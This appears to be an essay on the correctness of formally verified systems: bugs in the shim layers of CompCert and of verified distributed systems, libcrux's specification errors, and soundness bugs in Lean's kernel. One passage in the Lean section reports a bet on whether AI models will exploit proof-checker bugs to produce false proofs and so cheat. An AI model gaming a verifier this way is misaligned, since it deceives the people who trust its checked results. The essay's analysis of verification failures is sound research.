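The worst of the tool bugs made IronFleet's verifier accept any program, even one with a false assertion. Two mistakes caused this. IronFleet came with a 64-bit copy of Z3 and 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed on startup. Dafny then printed a normal summary with no errors, followed by a second message saying that the prover had died. NuBuild, which ran Dafny on each file and built the result, stopped reading after the first message, so it reported success and produced an executable. The developers corrected both mistakes, but until then any other Z3 crash, for example from lack of memory, could have had the same effect. On Linux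 and macOS, a third bug made Dafny report that the files had no errors if a user interrupted the verifier.

All of these mistakes were in the code around the prover. Fonseca and colleagues recommend a fail-safe design, in which anything unexpected counts as a failed verification.

### A few hundred lines of interface code

The trusted base of a system like Verdi includes an operating system, a compiler and a proof assistant, which together contain millions of lines of code. But Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs where verified and unverified parts meet, in components that are typically only a few hundred lines long. A team can read and test that much code thoroughly.

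The concentration of errors in the shim layers follows partly from the study's design. A proof removes errors from the code it covers, so the remaining errors have to be elsewhere. Fonseca and colleagues also excluded faults in the operating system, the verifier's core and the hardware, so they can't show that those parts have fewer errors than the shim layers. But there are good reasons to expect errors at the interfaces. Operating systems and compilers have many users who report faults, while each of the three systems had its own custom-built shim layer. Fonseca and colleagues also point out that a verified component fails only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a failure.

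MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the audit, mentions bugs of the same kind in the shim layer of FSCQ, a verified file system. One was a call to the wrong extracted function.

PK tests only the interfaces around the proved code. Three small programs take the place of the verified core, connect directly to Verdi's shim layer, and check the core's assumptions, for example that messages arrive intact and that the log survives a crash. A fuzzer also intercepts calls to the operating system and responds in ways that are allowed but difficult to handle, such as repeating and reordering packets, cutting disk writes short, and returning errors for no apparent reason.

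PK tests a specification by disabling random pieces of the implementation and running the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. For three of IronFleet's functions, PK needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to disable duplicate detection in a way that still passed verification. PK also tests the verifier by giving it programs that it should reject.

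PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, the check that could never fail and the false report after an interruption. Fonseca and colleagues designed PK with these bugs in mind, so its success rate here is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new system.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 serious bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in every system. The paper warns against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. The difference in protocol bugs is more informative, but it isn't overwhelming. LogCabin and ZooKeeper had only one each, so finding none in a single verified prototype could easily have been luck. Luck would be a less likely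 explanation for finding none in three verified systems after eight months of deliberate searching.

### CompCert, layer by layer

CompCert depends on accurate descriptions of C and of several processors. Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything its theorem assumes, from the proof assistant to the linker, in the official version and two research variants, including CompCert-KVX. They identify most of the errors they report by the source code change that fixed them, and none of the errors was in the proved passes.

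In the front end, they describe rare errors in how unproved code interprets C. One of them affected programs like this, which should return 5:

```
char a[2];
int main(void) {
  char a[5], b[sizeof a];
  return sizeof b;
}
```

The array `b` should be as long as the `a` declared just before it, which has five elements. CompCert instead used the `a` declared outside the function, so the result is 2.

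Most of the errors were at the other end, in expansion and printing. The printing code is mostly one long list of the text for each instruction. If an entry produces invalid text, the assembler rejects it and compilation fails, but the assembler accepts a valid instruction even if it is the wrong one, as happened with "nand" and with the arguments of fused multiply-add. Nobody had systematically tested each entry.

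The most serious error on their list was in the code that expands the pseudo-instruction for copying memory. This code needs registers for temporary storage and must avoid those that hold the source and destination addresses. Otherwise, loading the first piece of data overwrites an address that the copy still needs. CompCert's test for such overlaps was wrong on ARM, AArch64 (64-bit ARM), PowerPC and RISC-V. The faulty code compiled, assembled and linked without warning. The error affected some copies to or from the stack, and CompCert's *Release 3.10* (2021) corrected it. Another mistake in the same operation on AArch64 did less harm because the assembler rejected the instructions.

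CompCert-KVX reorders instructions to make programs run faster, using tables of how long each instruction takes. Its developers made a few mistakes in these tables. Such mistakes can make a program slower but can't change its answer, because the processors CompCert-KVX supports wait whenever a result isn't ready.

### Registers missing from the specification

CompCert's formal description of assembly code lists the registers that each pseudo-instruction overwrites. Monniaux and Boulmé report that these lists were incomplete on ARM, AArch64 and RISC-V.

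As far as Monniaux and Boulmé could tell, none of the omissions had ever caused CompCert to generate wrong code, because the compiler happened not to keep lasting values in the missing registers. But a developer could have added a new optimisation, proved it correct, and obtained a compiler that generated wrong code. They give the example of an optimisation that many compilers perform.

On RISC-V, a function call stores the return address in register X1. If the called function makes calls of its own, they overwrite X1, so the function first saves the address on the stack and restores it before returning. A leaf function, one that makes no calls, could skip this step and run faster, but CompCert doesn't skip it on RISC-V. Suppose a developer adds this optimisation, and a leaf function contains a pseudo-instruction whose list wrongly omits X1.

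1. The caller reaches the leaf function, and X1 now holds the return address, say 0x1000.
2. The function doesn't save X1. The developer has proved that this is safe, because according to the specification nothing in the function changes X1.
3. The pseudo-instruction runs. Its real instructions use X1 for an intermediate value, say 0x52.
4. The function finishes and jumps to the address in X1. The program continues from 0x52 instead of 0x1000.

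Coq would accept the proof of this optimisation because every step follows from the specification. Rechecking all of CompCert's proofs wouldn't reveal the omission. Tests of the old compiler couldn't have revealed it either, because the old compiler's output was correct. Someone would notice it only by comparing the list with the OCaml code or by testing the new optimisation on a leaf function of this kind.

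CompCert's developers corrected the lists in two releases in 2021. Version 3.5 had earlier corrected similar errors in the descriptions of a PowerPC register and of an x86 flag that floating-point comparisons set. According to the release notes from CompCert (2019), the generated code was right in both cases but "was proved correct against the wrong specification".

CompCert-KVX had another error of this type. Its processor offers a speculative load, which returns 0 for a forbidden address instead of stopping the program. In the formal description, such a load returned 0 for any address that is invalid in CompCert's model, including one just past the end of an array. But the processor forbids memory only in whole pages, and the bytes after an array are usually on a permitted page. A real load would return whatever was stored there, so an optimisation that relied on getting 0 could have been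 proved correct but still been wrong. The developers changed the description so that the load may return any value for these addresses.

To prevent mistakes about clobbered registers, Monniaux and Boulmé suggest replacing each complicated pseudo-instruction with several simple ones. Each simple one would always expand to the same sequence of real instructions and clobber the same registers. Proved code would select among them, and developers could test each expansion separately.

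### Memory allocation that never fails

C programs request memory with a function called `malloc`, which returns a null pointer if none is available. Careful programmers check for this:

```
p = malloc(n);
if (p == NULL) return ERROR;
```

In CompCert's model, memory is infinite and `malloc` always succeeds. A test for whether `malloc` returned null is therefore never true, and a proved optimisation could delete it. On a real machine that ran out of memory, the program would then continue with a null pointer. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that relies on `malloc` always succeeding. A research version called CompCertS removes the assumption of infinite memory, but it required a large extension of the compiler and its proofs.

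Verdi's proof also ignored the limits of memory, and Verdi crashed with a stack overflow as a result. In CompCert, this gap remains a risk for whoever writes the next optimisation.

### Axioms and extraction

Monniaux and Boulmé also examined the parts that specialists in proof assistants tend to worry about. Someone finds a critical bug in Coq about once a year. One such bug allowed a proof of "false", from which anything follows, using a type with more than 255 cases. A bug like this would affect CompCert only if a developer triggered it by accident, failed to notice anything odd, and used it to prove an optimisation that goes wrong too rarely for tests to catch, which Monniaux and Boulmé consider very unlikely. CompCert also adds a few axioms to Coq's logic, such as the rule that every statement is either true or false, and logicians have shown that these can't lead to a contradiction.

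Monniaux and Boulmé found no bug that came from the extractor or from the axioms that connect Coq to OCaml code. Academic researchers work hard to eliminate both, but Monniaux and Boulmé see "a chasm" between what interests these researchers and what would make verified compilers more reliable. They would give priority to checking CompCert's description of assembly code, and its conventions for calling other code, against real machines. A formal model of ARM instructions has passed ARM's own tests, but CompCert's model of the processor is too abstract to connect to it directly.

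In *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), Monniaux and Cyril Six had already named calling conventions, pseudo-instructions and the printing of assembly code as the most likely sources of bugs, ahead of Coq and OCaml. Later fixes fit the same pattern. According to the change log for CompCert's *Release 3.16* (2025), version 3.14 corrected the instruction that allocates a stack frame on Windows and the printing of a register name on ARM.

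Fonseca and colleagues' argument about Coq depends on developers being honest, because it concerns bugs that someone triggers by accident. They note that the correctness of verification tools matters more when the programmer is an adversary.

Replacing the proof assistant leaves the error-prone layers in place. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), AI coding agents moved CompCert's proved passes from Coq to Lean in six weeks. The new version still uses CompCert's unproved front end and printing code, and it needs additional trusted code to pass programs between them and Lean. Users can avoid only some of the risk. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes control software for nuclear plants whose developers strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions, but their code, like every program CompCert compiles, still goes through the expansion and printing stages.

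### Differences and limits

Both audits found errors around the verified core and none inside it, but the errors were different. In Verdi and Chapar, the developers mostly misjudged how networks, disks and operating systems behave when something goes wrong. CompCert's developers knew how their processors behaved, but had to record hundreds of small facts about them in both Coq and OCaml and keep the two consistent. Monniaux and Boulmé regard this as an ordinary engineering problem that systematic testing can solve. The network and disk errors are harder to eliminate by working through a list, because someone first has to think of the event that the model leaves out.

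IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar were research prototypes, and a company that relied on them would probably have found some of the bugs quickly. Verdi's developers fixed two of the bugs during the audit, before Fonseca and colleagues could report them. CompCert is a commercial product that has been used for years, so its remaining errors were in rare instructions and unusual combinations of registers. Monniaux and Boulmé write that CompCert has had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, but part of the difference is that many more people use and test GCC and LLVM.

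Four systems are too few to establish how often such errors occur, and Monniaux and Boulmé call it perilous to generalise from one project. Neither audit shows how many errors remain. Monniaux and Boulmé compiled their list largely from past corrections, which leave out any fault that nobody has noticed. Fonseca and colleagues searched for new faults, but one bug can hide another. They found the stack overflow at 500,000 missed requests only after applying fixes for the failures at 200 and 2,500.

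## Errors inside code that was called verified

The audits of CompCert and the three distributed systems found no errors in proved code, but testers and auditors still have reason to check code that has a proof. Critics have since found wrong specifications and a false lemma in a library whose developers called it verified. Other researchers found that a verified protocol lacked the security its proofs were supposed to guarantee, and in 2026 several people found ways to make Lean accept false theorems.

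### The libcrux audit

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, and hpke-rs, which encrypts messages with a recipient's public key. Libcrux implements two recent US standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. To verify this code, Cryspen uses a tool called Hax to translate parts of it into F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker that passes much of its work to the solver Z3.

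*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit counter supplied the number meant to make each message's encryption different. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter returned to zero and the numbers repeated, which with some ciphers lets an attacker forge messages.

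Another of the nine was in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. A signature contains a list of numbers, and in the smallest version of ML-DSA the verifier must reject the signature if any of them has an absolute value of 130,994 or more. libcrux tested for 262,066 instead because a constant had been doubled. The signature format can't represent a number larger than 131,072, so the test never rejected anything. Cryspen corrected the error in March 2026.

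*Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), by Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, explains how the build treated this code ("CE Labs" is the company's name for Cryspen). The build listed 27 ML-DSA modules for verification, mostly low-level arithmetic and encoding. F* accepted the other modules, including the main signing and verification code, without proof. On a 2025 conference slide in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, credited libcrux with a "formally verified implementation of ML-KEM and ML-DSA" without distinguishing between the two groups of modules.

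### Four errors in specifications and proofs

The remaining four errors were in the F* files, and none made the running code give a wrong answer. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes the three that concern ML-KEM.

ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits each. To decompress a number x, the program multiplies it by 3,329 and divides by 2ᵈ, rounding to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round a division by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the remainder, so the formula is

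⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

The Rust code was right, but the F* specification wrongly added 1,664 regardless of d. The author apparently copied that number from compression, where it is correct because compression divides by 3,329. For d = 4, the specification decompresses 1 to 312 instead of 208, and 0 to 104 instead of 0. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error in writing that the two formulas disagree on every input. For d = 11, they agree on about two-thirds of inputs, including 0.

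The specification of encryption had a different mistake. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials by transforming them into a form in which multiplication is fast, then transforming the product back. One line of the specification omitted the transformation back and added a transformed polynomial to two ordinary ones, which gives a meaningless sum. The Rust code and the English comment above it include the missing step, but the formal annotation on the same function repeats the error.

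An attempt to complete the proof would probably have failed, because the code and the specification compute different things, and the developers would then have found both mistakes. They missed them because the build had F* accept the connecting proof unchecked. Symbolic Software argues instead that even a complete proof would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definitions.

The ML-KEM proofs also contained a false lemma about a function that reads 12-bit numbers. According to the lemma, each number fits in a single bit. F* would have rejected the lemma if it had checked it, but the build skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated job in the repository that turned them on. Cryspen's status table marked the module as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "lax", meaning that F* doesn't check the proofs.

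The fourth error involved an axiom, a statement that F* accepts without proof. Libcrux uses Intel instructions that process several numbers at once, and its developers had to describe these instructions to F*. One definition was supposed to multiply x by y but multiplied x by itself. Several axioms described the correct behaviour, for example that multiplying a number by a power of two shifts its binary digits to the left. For x = 3 and y = 4, the definition gives 9 and the shift axiom gives 12. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so a proof that used both could establish a false claim about the code.

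It is less clear how much this mattered in practice. The developers had hidden the definition from Z3, which used only the axioms. Symbolic Software concludes that F* would accept incorrect code, but the axioms the company describes are true of real multiplication, so a proof that relied only on them would still hold for the processor.

### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, answered the first findings on 12 February, before Symbolic Software published any of these four errors. He wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," but acknowledged two errors in unproved parts of the running code. One was his own mistake, in fallback code for processors that lack a particular instruction. The newer ARM machines he tested on never ran that code. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* security advisory records that the fallback corrupted a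 standard hash function and, as a result, the results of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Bhargavan also pointed out that libcrux was still in pre-release and that its repository documents which modules have proofs. He cited the longer record of HACL*, an older library whose developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified F* code. In nine years of use, the developers twice had to correct a specification and then change the code and proofs to match. More often, users found errors in the 1,800 lines of unproved C that connect the library to different platforms. Proving libcrux's version of ML-KEM also led the team to a timing leak, later named KyberSlash, that was also present in widely used unverified implementations.

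The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a bug in verified code. If such a bug means that proved code gives a wrong answer, none of the four errors contradicts Bhargavan, and "vulnerability" is a strong word for them. But users who relied on Cryspen's status table would have believed that F* had checked a proof when it hadn't. Bhargavan also wrote that all the code must be reverified before the developers merge any change to the repository. This claim is hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's account of the build settings.

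A later bug could matter more to this dispute. In May 2026, RustSec (2026), a database of Rust security problems, recorded an error in libcrux's ML-DSA code for Intel's special instructions. An attacker could use a malicious verification key to make the library accept an invalid signature. This would be an error in proved, running code if F* had checked a proof that the function was correct, but it isn't established that such a proof existed.

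Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, although the two projects differed greatly in how they documented the scope of their proofs and in whether automated builds ran them. Improving the documentation and the automated builds takes little work compared with writing the proofs.

### The translation from Rust

Even when F* checks every proof, it checks them against Hax's translation of the Rust code, not the code itself. Hax translates in 35 unproven steps and relies on a library in which 113 operations are axioms. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) tests this translation with five small cryptographic programs, each written to expose a gap. All five compile, pass ordinary tests and go through Hax without warnings.

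One gap is in how Hax models arithmetic. In the model, an addition that overflows stops the program. Rust does this in debug builds, but in normal release builds the result wraps around to the other end of the range, as the counter in hpke-rs did. The model therefore omits the case where the program continues with a wrong number. A proof that every caller keeps its numbers in range rules this case out, but a caller without such a proof can still cause it.

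Another program uses the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of 32-bit numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. Hax's library for F* specifies only that a rotation takes a 32-bit number and returns one. F* therefore can't distinguish a rotation by 16 places from one by 15, and can't prove that the program implements the cipher correctly. A user who sees a successful check may wrongly assume that it covered the cipher, though the gap doesn't let anyone prove a false claim.

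Hax also lets developers add assumptions that F* accepts without proof. In one of Kobeissi's examples, a line of code sets a bit, and the next line assumes it is clear. F* can then prove anything about the rest of the function. A reviewer can search the source code for such assumptions, so they are easier to manage than an error hidden in the translator.

The other two programs contain loops that repeat until a condition holds. F* needs a quantity that decreases on each pass to show that such a loop ends. If the developer doesn't provide one, Hax supplies the constant 0, which can't decrease, and F* can't use the loop's body to prove anything about the result. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* calls this a bug with a one-line fix. An unrelated limitation kept F* from accepting these two programs in full verification mode, though it accepted the other three. Projects that use Hax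 accept such modules without full verification.

Fixing two further gaps would require a larger redesign. Hax's model leaves out Rust's references, which let one part of a program use another's data, and the clean-up code that runs when a program discards a value. To include them, Hax would have to start from a later stage of the Rust compiler, as a tool called Aeneas does.

Kobeissi built these programs himself, so they show which errors could get past Hax, not which ones have. Symbolic Software also confirmed by experiment that Hax generates real proof obligations for overflow and for a function's stated results, and it considers Hax reliable for code with bounded loops and precise specifications, such as much of the arithmetic in a cryptographic library.

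### A verified protocol that was insecure

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. The protocol must be sound, meaning that a cheating prover can't convince an honest verifier of a false statement, and zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

*Boosting the Performance of High-Assurance Cryptography* (Dittmer, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2023) presented a verified implementation of the Line-Point Zero-Knowledge protocol, developed in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and compiled into OCaml. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) reported attacks on both the soundness and the zero knowledge of that implementation. A prover could get honest verifiers to accept false statements, because the soundness proof was wrong. A verifier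 could recover the prover's secret, because the formal model used a deficient definition of zero knowledge. Vitor Pereira, who helped find these errors, had also worked on the original implementation.

The EasyCrypt proof of zero knowledge was based on a pen-and-paper proof from 2022, and Oechsner and colleagues found a gap in that proof too. Under some readings of the protocol and its security claim, a malicious verifier could learn the secret there as well.

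This is a more serious exception than the four errors in libcrux, where the running code was right and the formal text was wrong. Here the running code was insecure, and it violated the properties its developers believed they had proved. The specification was also harder to get right than those of seL4 and CompCert. Developers can check a description of a system call or a processor instruction against what the machine does, but a definition of secrecy has to cover everything an attacker might learn, and running the program doesn't show whether the definition is strong enough.

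### Faults in Lean

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have tested an enormous number of starting values, and all of them reached 1. Lean accepted Kumar's disproof, but it was invalid.

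The fault was in Lean's proof kernel, the component that is supposed to catch errors made elsewhere. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the kernel failed to check part of certain complicated data types. The rules of Lean's logic were sound, but the kernel did not fully enforce them. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The Lean team had a fix ready within an hour and released it the same day.

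Lean users who distrust the official kernel can recheck a proof with nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but a week-old version still accepted Kumar's proof because the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in that version, which the developers had just fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its code for these data types was ported from the official code.

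De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. Paulson (2026) was less impressed, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because these bugs came from a search for bugs and not from a proof that someone had relied on.

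Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and Coq's has them for recursive functions. Isabelle/HOL, which the seL4 team used, builds both outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction can't make the logic inconsistent. This takes much more work, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

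In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described a fault outside Lean's kernel, in a function for cutting up text. For some inputs, the function's compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so the company could derive a contradiction from the two answers and, from that, a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was in ordinary supporting code, like the runtime fault that fuzzing of lean-zip exposed.

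Anyone who used Lean to list the axioms the theorem depended on would have seen an extra one, which shows that the proof relies on the compiler. Trail of Bits doesn't report trying an independent checker, which would have encountered the same axiom and still left the user to decide whether to allow it. The Lean team fixed the memory-safety part of the problem within about three hours and the mismatch within five days.

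### Accidents and deliberate searches

Monniaux and Boulmé were thinking of accidents when they judged it very unlikely that a bug in Coq would affect CompCert. Most proofs that accidentally trigger a bug are of statements that are true anyway, so the software still works.

Someone who wants a false proof can search for a bug in the checker that ordinary users would almost never meet. Suppose the bug affects one in a billion of the proof steps that people ordinarily write. A project with a million such steps has about a 0.1% chance of meeting it, but a person or program searching for it can read the checker's source code and try the unusual cases first. Once found, the bug can be exploited every time, and a proof of "false" can be turned into a proof of anything. The author of such a proof also has no reason to report the bug.

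Using two checkers also gives less protection against a search than against random mistakes. If each checker wrongly accepted one proof in a million, and their mistakes were independent, only one proof in a trillion would get past both. But a search doesn't sample proofs at random, and it succeeds if it finds a single bad proof that both checkers accept. Kumar's proof got past both by combining a bug in one with a bug in the other.

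Before 2026, a search of this kind required a rare expert. But on 22 July, six days before the Collatz fix, Lean corrected another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an attacker could use that bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, where there were already simpler ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect the recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs, which uses a tool called comparator, but the Collatz bug did, as Lean (2026) warned in the notes for the later fix.

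All of these people were looking for bugs in order to report them, or published what they found. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet on whether AI models will exploit such bugs to cheat. The one who bets they will argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and says it is unclear whether OpenAI set out to find all the bugs it reported. Kumar's result was easy to doubt because it settled a famous problem, but a false proof that routine code is safe would attract much less attention.

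Few readers check AI-written proofs as carefully as this would require. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run several tests before trusting AI-generated Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically for these papers.

Lean's developers have responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that come with Lean, and a command that runs a proof through all of them. Anthropic's model Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that its checking algorithm never accepts a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime,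 so the developers also translated it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. An invalid proof would probably get past both versions only if Lean's compiler or runtime had a bug and Rust's had a matching one.

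## The service record of deployed verified systems

Years of use expose a system to events that no auditor thought of. People have used seL4 in products and projects for more than a decade, and CompCert for about as long.

### What the seL4 project counts

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in seL4's verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof. The project runs hundreds of tests on every change. The verified code has about 10,000 lines. Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of software, which would mean 10 to 30 bugs in code of this size.

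The unproved code had more defects. Even in verified configurations, the project found small defects in every area the proofs leave out, including hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and start-up code. It also found defects in unverified configurations, including mature ones such as multicore builds and virtualisation on x86, though these configurations still have a lower defect density than normal software.

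The count of zero is less remarkable than it looks because when proved code goes wrong on a real machine, the project blames whichever assumption failed. For example, the channel that Anna Lyons found in 2012 leaked information on a verified platform, but it didn't count because the cause was a gap in the hardware model. A mistake that the specification shares with the code doesn't count either. Almost nothing except an invalid proof could raise the count above zero, and the Foundation calls the result unsurprising for proved code. The faults outside the proofs are more informative because they show which assumptions failed, for how long and with what consequences.

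### Two faults fixed in 2024

Version 13.0.0 of the seL4 kernel, released in July 2024, fixed two faults rated critical in its release notes (seL4, 2024) because each could crash the whole system.

One was a null-pointer error in the code for virtual machines. seL4 can run a complete operating system, such as Linux, as a guest. A program called a virtual machine monitor manages the guest, and a kernel object called a VCPU holds the state of the guest's virtual processor. The monitor can ask the kernel to deliver an interrupt to the guest. In a multicore build, the kernel first has to find out which core the guest is running on, and this step went wrong:

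1. The monitor requests an interrupt for a VCPU that has no thread attached.
2. The kernel follows the VCPU's pointer to its thread to look up the core. The pointer is null, so the kernel reads from an address close to 0.
3. The kernel normally has no memory mapped there, so the processor reports a fault inside the kernel and the system stops.

On an unusual board with memory at that address, the kernel would treat whatever it found there as a core number. This was harmless if the number was valid. Otherwise, the kernel would write the value 1 a short distance past the end of a table, then wait forever for a core that doesn't exist. An attacker who controlled the memory near address 0 might, with a lot of luck, have used that single write to take over the system, but any other attacker could only have made it hang.

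Triggering the fault required a capability for an unattached VCPU. In a system with a fixed set of programs, only the initialiser can create VCPUs, and the standard initialiser never triggers the fault. A malicious monitor could detach a VCPU if it held the right capabilities, but a guest generally could not. The fault affected only multicore ARM builds with virtualisation in versions 12.0.0 and 12.1.0, and those builds have no proof. A refinement proof would have exposed it, because such a proof rules out null-pointer errors.

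The other critical fault was in a cache-management system call. Programs can use the call to invalidate a page, which means discarding the cached copy without saving any changes to main memory. This alters what the program will read next, so 64-bit ARM processors allow it only on pages with write permission. seL4 also allowed it on read-only pages. When the kernel issued the instruction for such a page, the processor raised an exception that crashed the kernel.

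An attacker could have used the fault to halt the machine but not to read or change data. Most systems built with Microkit or CAmkES, seL4's frameworks for systems with a fixed set of programs, don't give their components the capabilities needed to trigger it, but any component with the right to allocate kernel objects could have created those capabilities. The fault was present for more than six years, from version 5.0.0 until 13.0.0, in 64-bit ARM builds with hypervisor mode off. None of those builds had a proof.

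A proof of these builds would probably have missed the cache fault, because the seL4 proofs assume that cache operations are harmless.

### The change log since then

Two years later, the project found a similar crash in kernels that did have proofs. On 32-bit ARM, a program could map a page, map a page table, remove the table and keep a capability for the page, which was no longer mapped. A cache operation on that page crashed the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation, every earlier version had this fault, and it affected verified configurations with hypervisor mode off. These include the i.MX 6 board, which has the most complete set of proofs. The system call failed to return, although the refinement theorem implies that every system call returns.

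The table lists every fault in the security sections of the release notes from version 13.0.0 to 16.0.0.

| Fixed in | Fault | Present since | In verified builds? | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0, July 2024 | Null pointer on delivering an interrupt, multicore ARM | 12.0.0 | no | crash |
| 13.0.0 | Cache call on a read-only page, 64-bit ARM | 5.0.0 | no | crash |
| 13.0.0 | Cleared memory not written through to main memory, ARM | 4.0.0 | not stated | old data readable |
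| 14.0.0, November 2025 | Wrong bookkeeping for VCPUs, x86 | 4.0.0 | no | crash |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Cache call on an unmapped page, 32-bit ARM | first version | yes | crash |
| 16.0.0 | Jump to an attacker's address, x86-64 | 13.0.0 | no | attacker's code runs in the kernel |
| 16.0.0 | Register shared between threads, ARM with hypervisor mode | first version (32-bit), 9.0.0 (64-bit) | yes | one thread changes another's register |

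The worst of these was the jump on x86-64. When the processor failed to enter a virtual machine, a malicious monitor and guest working together could make the kernel jump to an address of their choice. Their code would then run with the kernel's privileges and could bypass all of seL4's protections. The faults in verified builds were milder and involved the hardware, either its cache operations or the registers the kernel saves when it switches threads.

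The fault with cleared memory was easy to observe but hard to exploit. A program that mapped the same memory twice, once with caching and once without, could still see the old contents through the uncached mapping. The notes rate the fault as medium. According to them, it broke functional correctness in the sense that a cleared page might not look cleared, but secure systems already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries, so the leak would stay within one domain.

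Some relevant entries are outside the security sections. The notes for version 14.0.0, from seL4 (2025), describe a fault that could undo a monitor's write to a virtual timer register. Alison Felizzi found it, and Ryan Barry found it independently while working on the integrity proof for 64-bit ARM. Proofcraft had completed the functional-correctness proof for that processor in 2024. The specification may have allowed the behaviour, or the fault may have been in register handling that the proof assumes is correct. In either case, work on the integrity proof exposed a fault that the functional-correctness proof had not ruled out. The proofs for mixed-criticality systems also uncovered several of the faults fixed in the July 2026 release.

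Hardware assumptions have also failed through no mistake by the kernel's developers. In April 2018, three months after the disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown, seL4 (2018) added defences against both on x86.

Version 15.0.0, which seL4 (2026) released in March 2026, listed no security fixes.

### Outsiders who read the unproved code

Some of these reports came from outside the project. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the developers that seL4 used the same instructions to pin TLB entries on two ARM processor designs, although ARM documents those instructions for only one of them. As far as the developers could tell, the instructions had no effect on the other design, so they removed them there. The centre also reported that a function lacked a bounds check, which was harmless because the kernel never called the function often enough to exceed the bound. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality,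 a company building a cloud-hosting platform on seL4, reported and fixed the bookkeeping fault on x86.

Later in 2026, version 17.0.0 followed an audit of code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover, along with fixes to unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting "a number of these issues" but did not say how many or how Anthropic had found them. Anthropic probably used AI for some of the work. Its *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years in other open-source code.

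The announcement lists no errors in the proved code, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because the audit concentrated on everything else. Proofs are meant to let reviewers focus on unproved code, but this means people search the proved part of the kernel less thoroughly than the rest.

### Red teams and the Little Bird

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, tested seL4 against skilled attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme's main aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team of professional hackers hired by DARPA broke into the original version and gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it wherever they liked.

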